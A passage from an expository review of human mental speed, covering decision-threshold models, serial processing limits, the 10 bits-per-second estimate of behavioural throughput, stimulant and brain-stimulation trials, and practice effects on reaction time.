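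These figures show the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Someone who lowers the distance from 2 to 1 answers 292 milliseconds sooner but makes more than six times as many errors. The last column gives the information conveyed per second, counting an unreliable answer as less than one bit. Hurrying raises this rate only up to a point. At the lowest distance, the person answers more than twice as often as at 2 but conveys less than half as much information per second.

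A higher drift rate makes decisions both faster and more accurate. If v doubled to 4 while the thresholds stayed 2 apart, the mean response would take 550 milliseconds and about one answer in 3,000 would be wrong. Running the same brain at k = 2 would instead make both drift and noise build up twice as fast. If the evidence also arrived at twice the rate, the decision would take half as long and errors would stay at 1.8 per cent.

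Researchers estimate v, B and the non-decision time by fitting the model to the full distributions of a person's response times for right and wrong answers. A longer non-decision time delays every response equally. A lower drift rate or a wider gap between thresholds mostly delays the slow responses, but a lower drift rate produces more errors and a wider gap produces fewer.

### Slower with age, or more careful

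Reactions slow from about age twenty, and many psychologists took this to mean that mental speed peaks then. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) lists several other possible causes of the slowing, including poorer eyesight, slower movement and greater caution. Unlike an average response time, the diffusion model can distinguish between these causes.

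von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, fitted the model to data from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80. The data came from Project Implicit, a website where visitors sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can. Responses slowed from about twenty, but until about sixty the slowing came mainly from greater caution and longer non-decision time. According to PsyPost, the drift rate fell very slightly after fifty and then at an accelerating pace after sixty. In the table above, a person who moved the thresholds from 1 to 2 would look much slower on a stopwatch while taking in evidence at exactly the same rate.

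The sample was large, but the older and younger participants were different people, and seventy-year-olds who take tests on a website may be sharper than most people their age. Two researchers raised other problems in interviews with Medical Xpress (2022). Madden wanted to see a variety of tasks, since the study relied on one. Boustani pointed out that the study couldn't separate normal ageing from early Alzheimer's disease, which may account for part of the decline after sixty.

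Other tasks give different results. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) used data from 75 people aged 23 to 87 who played a brain-training game. Their response times began to rise around age fifty, and their drift rate for the target fell with age. An earlier study by von Krause and others, *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, covered a wider set of verbal and figural tasks, and in many of them drift rates rose until about thirty and then fell steadily until about sixty. The long plateau may therefore be specific to quick, easy sorting. The safer conclusion is that raw reaction times exaggerate the loss of mental speed in middle age.

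### One decision at a time

When a person has to make two decisions in quick succession, the second is usually delayed. Suppose someone must press one of two keys to classify a tone, and name a letter that appears shortly afterwards. Each task alone takes 400 milliseconds: 100 to perceive the signal, 200 to decide and 100 to respond. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it 150 milliseconds after the tone but is still deciding about the tone until 300. If the brain can make only one of these decisions at a time, the second runs from 300 to 500 and the person names the letter at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after it appeared instead of the usual 400.

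Psychologists call the extra 150 milliseconds the psychological refractory period. Its cause is unrelated to the refractory period of a nerve cell, the millisecond or so after firing when the cell can't fire again. In this example, there is no wait if the signals are at least 200 milliseconds apart, and each millisecond less than that adds a millisecond to the wait.

People respond to the tone with a hand and to the letter by voice, so the two responses don't use the same muscles. Slowing different stages of the letter task shows which stage has to wait. If the letter is faint and takes an extra 50 milliseconds to perceive, the person is ready to decide at 200 milliseconds instead of 150. That is still before the first decision ends, so the response should come no later than before. But if choosing the right name takes 50 milliseconds longer, the response should come 50 milliseconds later.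 Experiments that the psychologist Harold Pashler reviewed in 1994 found both patterns, which suggests that people can perceive one signal while deciding about another but can't make both decisions at once.

This is the main laboratory evidence for a serial stage, the part of human cognition that handles roughly one decision at a time. Some psychologists think the two decisions share a limited capacity and slow each other down instead of forming a strict queue. Both accounts predict much the same delays in simple experiments, and under both, a second task adds time.

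Similar limits appear when people don't have to respond quickly. *Artificial Stupidity* groups the refractory period with the small capacity of visual short-term memory and with the attentional blink, in which people looking for two items in a rapid stream of images often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Zheng and Meister add that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would give them an enormous advantage when playing against the clock. Guests at a party can follow only one conversation at a time, even if they can hear several.

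### Ten bits per second

If people make decisions one at a time, their total throughput depends on how many they can make per second and how much information each one carries. Zheng and Meister reviewed nearly a century of laboratory studies, along with records from games and memory contests, and estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

They start by asking how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do in the next second. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is the entropy

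H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

They then subtract the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew the task and everything the person had done so far. This uncertainty comes from noise, such as typing errors. It is zero for someone who performs the task perfectly, so that person's information rate is the entropy of the correct actions per second.

An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words a minute, so the calculation is

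2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about 1 bit, compared with the 4.7 bits it would carry if all 26 letters were equally likely. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits, which would put the typist at 10 to 15 bits per second. Typists seem to rely on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type much more slowly than this typist. The New York Times (2024) reports an average of 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers, or about 4 bits per second at 1 bit per character.

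A typist's fingers might be the limit, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. Tommy Cherry, who set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, spent about 5.5 seconds looking:

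65 bits ÷ 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

He spent the other 7.3 seconds or so solving the cube. If movement were the bottleneck, a competitor should need far less time to look at the cube than to turn it.

Short-term memory might also limit the cuber. Speed cards require longer storage, because contestants memorise the order of a shuffled deck and recall it after a break. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. The record holder in 2018 looked through it for 12.74 seconds, which gives 17.7 bits per second, and began recalling it five minutes after first seeing it. Keeping the information for minutes instead of seconds didn't lower the rate.

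These and most of the other activities in Zheng and Meister's table come within a factor of about five of 10 bits per second, above or below:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Fast, accurate arm movements | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
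| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising drawn objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The table's figure for speech, 39 bits per second, comes from recordings in 17 languages. Languages spoken at more syllables per second carried less information per syllable, so the overall rate was similar in all of them. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the true rate is lower, because the calculation leaves in much of the redundancy of language. The table's figure for listening to English at 160 words a minute is only 13 bits per second, which indicates the size of the correction. Listeners take in the same words that speakers produce, so most of the gap between 13 and 39 must come from how the information was measured.

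The reading rate is based on the assumption that readers take in seven to nine letters, at 1 bit per letter, during each eye pause of 200 to 250 milliseconds. That is roughly 340 to 540 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a typical speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second. Speed readers can reach 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

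In a test of object recognition, experimenters showed people 16 drawings for half a second, and most people could name two. If each name is one of about a thousand, two names carry 20 bits, and dividing by half a second gives 40 bits per second. But this calculation leaves out any time spent processing the drawings after they vanished.

Some of the figures for games are inconsistent. Zheng and Meister list about 7 bits per second for the best Tetris players, but their starting assumptions of 36 possible placements and three or four pieces a second imply 16 to 21. For a StarCraft champion, they list 10 in the table but calculate 16.7 in the appendix. They describe all their figures as rough. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They independently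 estimated the capacity of cognitive control at 3 to 4 bits per second, slightly below the lowest figure in Zheng and Meister's table. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore best read as an order of magnitude, covering rates from a few bits per second to a few tens.

### A billion bits in

The senses take in far more than the 10 bits per second of human behaviour. The cones, the light-sensitive cells that people use in daylight, produce a voltage with about 100 distinguishable levels that can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for noisy channels gives 270 bits per second for each cone, or 1.6 billion for the six million in one eye. Zheng and Meister round the total to 10⁹ and call its ratio to the rate of behaviour, 100 million, perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

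The ratio depends on where one measures the input. The cones could carry a billion bits per second under ideal conditions, but the retina compresses the signal before it leaves the eye. Zheng and Meister estimate that the million fibres of the optic nerve carry at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite another calculation, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs, that gives about 10 million. With these estimates, the ratio measured at the optic nerve is between one million and ten million.

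Zheng and Meister also point out that a cortical neuron firing a few times a second, at about 2 bits per spike, transmits roughly 10 bits per second, about as much as a whole person. Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second for the human cortex would reduce this to about a third of a bit per second. Even at that rate, the cortex's 19 billion neurons would together transmit some 6 billion bits per second, nearly all of it within the brain.

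### What the estimate leaves out

Much of what the nervous system does never reaches awareness. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", in *Nature Neuroscience*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput.

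Meister accepts that the measurements mostly cover conscious activity. He writes in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, in Neith, that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle, but that he knows of no demonstrated case. He and Zheng also argue that unconscious learning may take in surprisingly little information. Kittens raised among vertical stripes see a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganises to match. Even a perfect adjustment to the new range would take only about 2 bits, since log₂(180 ÷ 40) is 2.2. But this example concerns a slow change in wiring, so it reveals little about how the brain controls the body from moment to moment during a stumble.

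Part of this disagreement is about what counts as signal. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. Whether a typist holds a key for 91 or 92 milliseconds doesn't change the text, so they don't count it. Jiang gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The turn requires a precise grip, coordinated muscles and constant correction by touch, but Zheng and Meister's method counts only the choice of turn.

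The information rate depends on the task. If a typist also had to strike each key with one of eight levels of force, each keystroke would carry 3 more bits. Ten keystrokes a second would then carry 40 bits instead of 10, provided the typist could control force that precisely without slowing down. Pianists do need to control force and timing, and Zheng and Meister set aside activities such as dancing because their information rate is hard to define. Their estimate is strongest for tasks that consist of distinct choices, which also depend most on the serial stage. Sauerbrei's objection therefore narrows the range of tasks the estimate covers but doesn't show that deliberate thought is faster.

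The game of Twenty Questions suggests that thought is slow even when it requires no movement. One player takes a few seconds to think of a thing, and the other tries to identify it with 20 yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can single out one of about a million things, so if the guesser usually wins, the first player has produced about 20 bits in a few seconds, or at most 10 bits per second. Many people nonetheless feel that they think faster than they can express. Zheng and Meister compare this feeling to a well-known illusion about vision. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, but a whole scene seems sharp and colourful because they find detail wherever they look. Similarly, a person who could think any of a thousand thoughts in the next second may feel able to think them all.

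Jiang is more cautious and regards the size of any faster inner stream of plans or meanings as an open empirical question, since all the existing estimates come from behaviour. Memory contests avoid the need for quick movement, but they measure only what a contestant can report afterwards. A thought that left no memory and changed no action wouldn't show up in any of these measurements. If there is no faster inner stream, a brain implant would let a healthy person communicate little faster than a telephone does, as Zheng and Meister predict.

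### A limit without a known cause

No one has explained why deliberate thought is so slow. Delays in nerve cells limit how quickly one step can follow another, but they don't explain why the brain can't make many decisions at once, the way it processes all parts of an image at once. Scientific American quotes Meister as saying that a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second, would make the discrepancy much smaller.

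A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to explain why people decide so slowly. Zheng and Meister cite a realistic simulation of a decision circuit that used only 2,000 model neurons and reproduced many results from experiments on monkeys. Hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an early image-recognition program, sorted pictures into a thousand categories with 650,000 artificial neurons. A fruit fly uses fewer than 200,000 neurons for everything it does, including flight and courtship, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as about 5,000 flies.

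Noise in individual cells doesn't explain the limit either, since a single optic nerve fibre can signal when a visual feature arrives, accurate to within about a millisecond. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited resource. Meister calls this "almost comically unspecific" in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, because no one has identified the resource.

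People may think about one thing at a time because their ancestors never needed to do more. The first nervous systems steered small animals towards food and away from danger. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it has little use for many decisions at once. Zheng and Meister suggest that abstract thought reuses this machinery and so has the same restriction. This might explain why the restriction arose, but it doesn't identify the circuit that causes it today.

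They also suggest that the extra neurons may be needed for switching between tasks. Making tea involves about 45 short subtasks, and a driver looks from the road to the mirrors to the speedometer, using different information each time. Setting up the right connections every few hundred milliseconds could take far more circuitry than any single decision. Most experiments would miss this, because they have an animal or a person repeat one simple choice hundreds of times. Meister and his colleague Ueli Rutishauser therefore plan to record from individual neurons in the frontal cortex of epilepsy patients while the patients drive a simulated car. These patients already have electrodes there for medical reasons.

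## Stimulants and brain stimulation

Caffeine, methylphenidate, amphetamine and modafinil make people more alert, and tired people usually react faster after taking them. In well-rested people, measured reaction times improve by only a few per cent, and the drugs can make people slower on hard problems. Electric currents and magnetic pulses applied to the head can also change response times a little, but the results have been hard to repeat.

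### What the drugs change

Adenosine builds up in the brain during waking hours, partly because cells make it as they use ATP for energy. It binds to receptors on neurons and reduces the release of other transmitters, including dopamine, which makes a person drowsy. *Caffeine and Cognitive Functions in Sports* (Lorenzo Calvo, Fei and colleagues, 2021) explains that caffeine has a chemical structure similar to adenosine's, so it can block the same receptors. The adenosine remains, so drowsiness returns as the caffeine wears off.

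The other three drugs act mainly on dopamine and noradrenaline, two transmitters that adjust how strongly large groups of neurons respond to their other inputs. Dopamine plays a large part in motivation, and noradrenaline in alertness. After releasing these transmitters, neurons take them back in through proteins called transporters. Methylphenidate, prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder under names such as Ritalin, blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the noradrenaline transporter, so both transmitters act for longer. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports that dextroamphetamine works in the same way and also makes neurons release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, weakly blocks the dopamine transporter and alters several other transmitters, but how it keeps people awake remains unclear.

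Blocking a receptor or a transporter at a synapse doesn't change a nerve fibre's thickness or myelin, so it has almost no effect on conduction velocity. In the 200-millisecond button press described earlier, signals spend about 35 milliseconds on the long fibres from eye to brain and from brain to hand. The clearest gain from caffeine in the trial below was 13 milliseconds. If faster conduction were the cause, signals would have to travel about 60 per cent faster, covering those fibres in 22 milliseconds.

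The drugs are more likely to affect the decision, or the readiness to make one. An alert person misses fewer signals and may gather evidence faster, which corresponds to a higher drift rate. A more motivated person may raise or lower the decision thresholds, so a stimulant could make someone faster on one task and slower on another. Most drug trials report only average response times, which don't show whether the drift rate or the thresholds changed.

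### A gain of 13 milliseconds

Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 healthy, well-rested men aged 21 to 36. The men were split into three groups of 16, which took 200 milligrams of caffeine (about two cups of coffee), 20 milligrams of methylphenidate or 200 milligrams of modafinil. Each man took his drug and a placebo on separate days about a week apart, and neither he nor the experimenters knew which was which. Testing began 90 minutes after the dose.

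The last test measured how quickly the men responded to a counter that appeared on a screen at unpredictable moments. Responses on such a test are slower than the fastest button presses, partly because attention wanders.

| Drug | Mean on placebo | Mean on drug | Reduction | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 403 ms | 390 ms | 3.2% | 1.03 |
| Methylphenidate | 412 ms | 391 ms | 5.1% | 1.05 |
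| Modafinil | 387 ms | 375 ms | 3.1% | 1.03 |

The last column is the time on placebo divided by the time on the drug, which for caffeine is 403 ÷ 390, or about 1.03. Only the caffeine result was statistically significant. Methylphenidate produced a larger average gain, but the men's responses varied too much to rule out chance. Even on placebo, the three groups differed by up to 25 milliseconds, nearly twice the effect of caffeine.

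A whole brain running at k = 1.03 would gain about half an hour of thought over a sixteen-hour day, but caffeine didn't have that effect. In a test of joining the numbers from 1 to 90 in order, the men took an average of 57.2 seconds with caffeine and 60.4 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their scores for reasoning, working memory and creativity didn't improve significantly either. The k in the table therefore applies only to one response on one test, unlike an emulation's k, which applies to everything it does.

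Even the small gain from caffeine doesn't always appear. Lorenzo Calvo and colleagues pooled six small trials of simple reaction time in people who took caffeine before or during exercise, and found an average effect close to zero. The trials had only 54 participants by their count, too few to exclude a moderate gain or loss. Exercise also raises alertness, so caffeine may have added less.

### Why an effect size is not a speed ratio

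Reviews that combine many trials rarely report milliseconds, because the trials use different tests. They usually convert each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (mean on drug − mean on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Reviewers often reverse the sign of the standardized mean difference (SMD) for reaction times, so that a positive number means better performance. By a common convention, an SMD of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

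In the caffeine trial, the men's reaction times had a standard deviation of about 47 milliseconds, so a gain of 13 milliseconds gives an SMD of 0.28. The same gain would give an SMD of 1 if the men had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 13 milliseconds, and 0.1 if they had varied more, with a standard deviation of 130 milliseconds. In all three cases, k would be 1.03.

Even within one trial, the effect size depends on the choice of standard deviation. Each man took both caffeine and placebo, so one can also divide the average gain by the standard deviation of the individual gains. The trial's test statistic implies that this was about 13 or 14 milliseconds, which gives an effect size of nearly 1. Caffeine shortened the men's reaction times by 3 per cent, but a reader who saw only the effect size might think the change was much larger.

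*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 articles on adults who were not sleep-deprived. The overall standardized mean difference was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, while dextroamphetamine had no significant effect. Methylphenidate's largest effects were on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) found an average effect of 0.10 for modafinil across 19 trials, and the effect on processing speed did not differ significantly from the effect on other abilities. An earlier review of methylphenidate and amphetamine, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), covered 48 studies with 1,409 participants and also found small effects.

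If an SMD of 0.12 applied to a reaction test like the one in the caffeine trial, it would mean a gain of less than 6 milliseconds, or 1.4 per cent. But the reviews combine response times with counts of words remembered and mistakes avoided, and an extra remembered word can't be converted into a value of k. The reviews give good grounds for expecting small benefits in rested people, but no general figure for how much faster stimulants make those people.

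Some reviews of reaction time report much larger effects. *Effects of Caffeine–Taurine Co-Supplementation on Exercise Performance* gives an SMD of −1.49 for caffeine combined with taurine, an ingredient of many energy drinks, where a negative value means faster responses. But the results varied so much that the predicted result of a comparable new study ranges from −7.56, an enormous improvement, to +4.57, an enormous slowdown. Leaving out one study shrank the average effect to −0.64.

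### Restoring a tired brain

Tired people have more to gain from a stimulant because they have lost some of their normal speed. Suppose someone reacts in 300 milliseconds when rested, slows to 360 after a night awake and gets back to 320 with caffeine. The person is now 13 per cent faster than when tired (k = 360 ÷ 320 = 1.13) but still 6 per cent slower than when rested (k = 300 ÷ 320 = 0.94).

Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, studied this kind of tiredness in 32 volunteers from the Dutch air force, 21 of them pilots. On separate nights, the volunteers took 200 milligrams of modafinil, 300 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo just after midnight, when they had typically been awake for 17 hours. They did a set of tests at six each evening and repeated it through the night until eight in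 the morning.

Reactions slowed during the night, but less with caffeine or modafinil. The difference from placebo appeared two hours after the dose on a simple reaction test and after four hours on a harder task, in which the volunteers steered a dot with a joystick while watching for a particular shape. The drugs also reduced lapses, responses that take half a second or longer. By morning, people on modafinil did better on the simple test than people on caffeine, as expected, since modafinil stays in the body longer. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues describe these results as less impairment compared with the evening before.

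When the volunteers guessed which capsule they had taken, they were right 57 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the trial had stayed blind, but random guessing among three options would be right only about a third of the time. Some volunteers probably noticed the effects, and expecting to be alert may have helped them a little.

Trials with more severe sleep loss had similar results. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven trials in military personnel, including the Dutch one. Caffeine improved vigilance and responses by a standardized mean difference of 0.73, and complex thinking by 0.54. Some participants were US Navy trainees who had hardly slept for 72 hours. In a Canadian trial described in the review, caffeine restored the speed at which tired soldiers hit targets but did not improve their precision.

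The SMDs of 0.73 in exhausted soldiers and 0.12 in rested volunteers aren't directly comparable, since the drugs, tests and people all differ. But *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports the same pattern for a single drug, modafinil. It helps sleep-deprived people more than rested people with vigilance, memory and the control of attention and planning, but repeated doses did not stop performance from declining during long periods without sleep.

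Besides tiredness, a stimulant can partly reverse impairment from a brain injury. *Effects of Methylphenidate on Cognitive Function in Adults with Traumatic Brain Injury* pooled five studies in which people with such injuries had to choose between responses. They chose faster on methylphenidate, with a standardized mean difference of about 0.8, although the studies varied greatly. These results provide little evidence on whether methylphenidate can make a healthy brain faster than normal.

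### More effort and slower answers

A chess experiment suggests that stimulants don't speed up thought in general. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Andreas Franke, Klaus Lieb and their colleagues had 39 male chess players take each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. Each day the players took two doses and played twenty 15-minute games against a computer program set to match their strength. On every drug they spent longer over their moves than on placebo, and lost more games by running out of time.

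Across all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved the players' results. In the 2,876 games left after the researchers excluded losses on time, players scored higher on methylphenidate and modafinil than on placebo. In *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from ECNP, the society behind the journal, Lieb compared the improvement to having the white pieces in every game. In *Doping im Schachsport*, a review of doping in chess, Wessendorf (2026) estimates that the improvement could add half a point in a nine-round tournament, but notes that losses on time offset part of it.

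The claim that the drugs improve chess therefore depends on excluding losses that the drugs contributed to. The players as a group lost more games on time with each stimulant than with the placebo, so the exclusion removes a larger share of defeats from the drug days. The better scores in the remaining games may still be real, because longer thought often leads to better moves, which might be an advantage in a slow tournament game. Mainz University Medical Center's *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess* quotes Lieb as saying that other researchers need to replicate the results before anyone draws firm conclusions.

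Bowman and colleagues gave 40 young adults a puzzle called the knapsack problem. Participants saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had to choose the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. They could move items in and out for up to four minutes. Each person did the puzzles on four days, at least a week apart, after taking 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo.

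People taking the first two drugs worked harder, making six or seven more moves per puzzle and taking longer to submit an answer. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones with placebo. They still found the best solution about half the time, with no significant change, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. With modafinil, the increases in time and moves were smaller and could have been due to chance.

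People made worse moves on all three drugs. Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of moves as the average value gained per move, and it fell by as much as if the puzzles had become considerably harder. People's first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching more randomly. The time per move did not clearly change.

The drugs' effects varied widely around these averages. People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and those who were below average on placebo tended to gain more. The researchers also gave everyone standard tests, including two of reaction time, but a drug's effect on a person's test scores didn't predict its effect on that person's puzzle solving. So even if a stimulant reliably made people press a button a few milliseconds faster, that would be little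 evidence of how it affects harder thinking.

People on stimulants persisted for longer in both trials, but only the chess players seem to have benefited, and only when they had enough time. This may be because experienced players already know which moves are worth examining closely, while most people have no trained method for packing a knapsack. The trials also used different doses and measures of success, so this explanation is a guess.

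Studies of simpler tasks also suggest that stimulants affect effort more than speed. In *Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task*, mice completed more high-effort trials for a reward after a moderate dose of amphetamine, but a higher dose made them slower to finish the first trial. In *Modafinil Increases the Latency of Response in the Hayling Sentence Completion Test*, healthy volunteers took longer to complete sentences after taking modafinil.

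### Tolerance, sleep and dose

Regular users may get less from a stimulant because the brain adapts to it. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues report that some aircrew find caffeine supplements ineffective, possibly because they already drink so much coffee. Habitual coffee drinkers who skip their morning cup may also slow down from withdrawal, and the next cup then mostly restores their normal speed. Caffeine can therefore seem more powerful in everyday life than it is in a rested person who rarely uses it.

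Stimulants can also disrupt sleep. The body takes 4 to 6 hours to clear half of a dose of caffeine and 12 to 15 hours to clear half of a modafinil dose, so someone who takes modafinil at 9 a.m. still has about half of it in their blood between 9 p.m. and midnight. In the trial by Repantis and colleagues, some of the men had trouble sleeping after a single dose of methylphenidate or modafinil. If a drug saves half an hour during the day but shortens sleep by an hour, the user may be slower the next day than if they had not taken it.

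*The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* found no significant difference between 100- and 200-milligram doses of modafinil. Many researchers think that the front of the brain works best at a moderate level of dopamine, so people already near that level have little to gain from more and could do worse. Wessendorf lists a racing heart, high blood pressure and insomnia among the typical side effects of stimulants, along with a risk of dependence and, very rarely, psychosis.

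### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current, usually one or two thousandths of an ampere, between electrodes on the scalp. Much of it flows through the skin instead of the brain. The current that reaches the brain shifts the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than a thousandth of a volt, while a resting neuron typically needs a shift of 10 to 20 thousandths to fire. This is too little to make a resting neuron fire, but it can slightly change when a neuron already close to its threshold fires.

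Transcranial magnetic stimulation is much stronger. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces a current in the cortex below and can make neurons fire. Repeated pulses can make the area more or less excitable for some time afterwards. Like stimulants, both methods leave conduction velocity unchanged.

A single weak magnetic pulse over the motor cortex can shorten a simple reaction by a few tens of milliseconds if it arrives at about the same time as the signal to respond. If a 200-millisecond reaction fell to 175, the equivalent k would be 1.14, more than any stimulant achieved in the trial by Repantis and colleagues. Part of the gain may come from the coil's click, since people react faster to a light when a sound accompanies it. The method also requires equipment that detects the signal and fires the pulse at the right moment, and such equipment could respond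 to the signal without the person.

The evidence for longer-lasting effects is mixed. In 2014, André Brunoni and Marie-Anne Vanderhasselt reviewed studies in which people watched a stream of items and reported when one matched the item a few places earlier. Both electrical and magnetic stimulation over the front of the brain made responses slightly faster, but only magnetic stimulation also made them more accurate. Some participants were patients, so the average partly reflects the restoration of impaired function. A standardized mean difference of 0.2, conventionally considered small, would amount to about 9 milliseconds, or 2 per cent, if response times varied as much as they did in the caffeine trial.

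In 2015 Jared Horvath and his colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of electrical brain stimulation in healthy adults. They counted only outcomes that at least two research groups had measured, and found no reliable effect on any of them. Other researchers objected that the review had left out relevant studies and combined experiments that were too different to average. Stimulation could therefore still have an effect with certain electrode positions, tasks and people, but a gain that appears only under such specific conditions is hard to distinguish from chance.

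Chance results are more likely when studies are small and when experimenters can vary the position of the electrodes, the strength of the current and the timing of the test. Skulls and folds of the cortex differ from person to person, so the same current at the scalp produces different electric fields in the brain. Participants can sometimes feel whether the current is on, which makes a convincing placebo difficult. A real gain of 2 per cent could still exist, but researchers would need large trials with the analysis fixed in advance to detect it.

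## Practice, faster input and brain-computer interfaces

Practice speeds people up far more than stimulants do, but mostly at the task they practise. Someone who hunts for each key might go from typing 10 words a minute to 60 within a year or two, but would brake for a red light no sooner than before.

### From counting to remembering

In 1991 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp asked people to judge whether sums made of letters were true. "A + 2 = C", for example, is true because C comes two letters after A. Beginners counted through the alphabet, and each letter they counted added about half a second to their response time. After about a dozen sessions with the same problems, adding five took hardly longer than adding two. When the experimenters switched to letters the participants hadn't practised, each letter counted again added about half a second.

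The participants sped up mainly by remembering the answers rather than by counting faster. According to a theory Logan published in 1988, every attempt at a problem leaves its own memory, and on the next attempt the answer comes from whichever finishes first, the counting or the recall of one of these memories. Having more memories makes it more likely that one of them will produce the answer quickly, though each new one helps less than the last. Psychologists call a skill automatic when the response comes from memory in this way, with few deliberate steps and little attention.

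Plotted against the number of attempts, the time a task takes usually follows a learning curve of roughly this form:

T = A + B × N^(−c)

T is the time on attempt number N, A is the time that no amount of practice removes, B is the time that practice can remove, and c sets how fast B disappears. If A is 0.5 seconds, B is 3.5 and c is 0.5, the first attempt takes 4 seconds, the hundredth 0.85 and the ten-thousandth 0.54. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found in 1981 that this curve fits a wide range of tasks. Andrew Heathcote and colleagues argued in 2000 that the curve comes partly from averaging many people's times, and that an exponential curve fits individuals better. Both curves have large early gains and a floor, which includes delays in the eye, the nerves and the muscles that practice barely changes.

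Practice also shortens the wait at the serial stage. In the earlier example of a tone followed 50 milliseconds later by a letter, each decision took 200 milliseconds, so the letter had to wait 150. If practice cuts the decision about the tone to 80 milliseconds, the letter waits only 30. Mark Van Selst and colleagues found in 1999 that long practice on a similar pair of tasks shrank the delay by more than four-fifths. The two decisions may still have happened one after the other, but so quickly that the second rarely had to wait.

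Logan's theory also explains why the gain from practice stays within the task. Remembering that A + 2 = C does not help someone solve K + 4. Practice can carry over when two tasks share steps, as typing in French and typing in English do, but memorising answers does not make a person generally faster at working out new ones.

### Training older people to see faster

The largest test of whether mental speed can be trained is ACTIVE, an American trial that began in 1998. It randomly assigned about 2,800 people aged 65 and over to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to no training. Each course had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the speed training, which participants did on a computer. They identified an object that appeared briefly in the centre of the screen, then did so while also spotting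 a target towards the edge. As participants improved, the images appeared for less time.

Immediately after training, 87 per cent of the speed group had reliably improved on a test of processing speed, compared with 31 per cent of untrained people. Five years later, the group was still ahead by 0.76 standard deviations (Willis, Tennstedt and colleagues, 2006, *Long-term Effects of Cognitive Training on Everyday Functional Outcomes in Older Adults*). *Long-term studies in cognitive training for older adults*, a review, reports a medium-to-large effect even after ten years, which is longer than any effect found in a stimulant trial.

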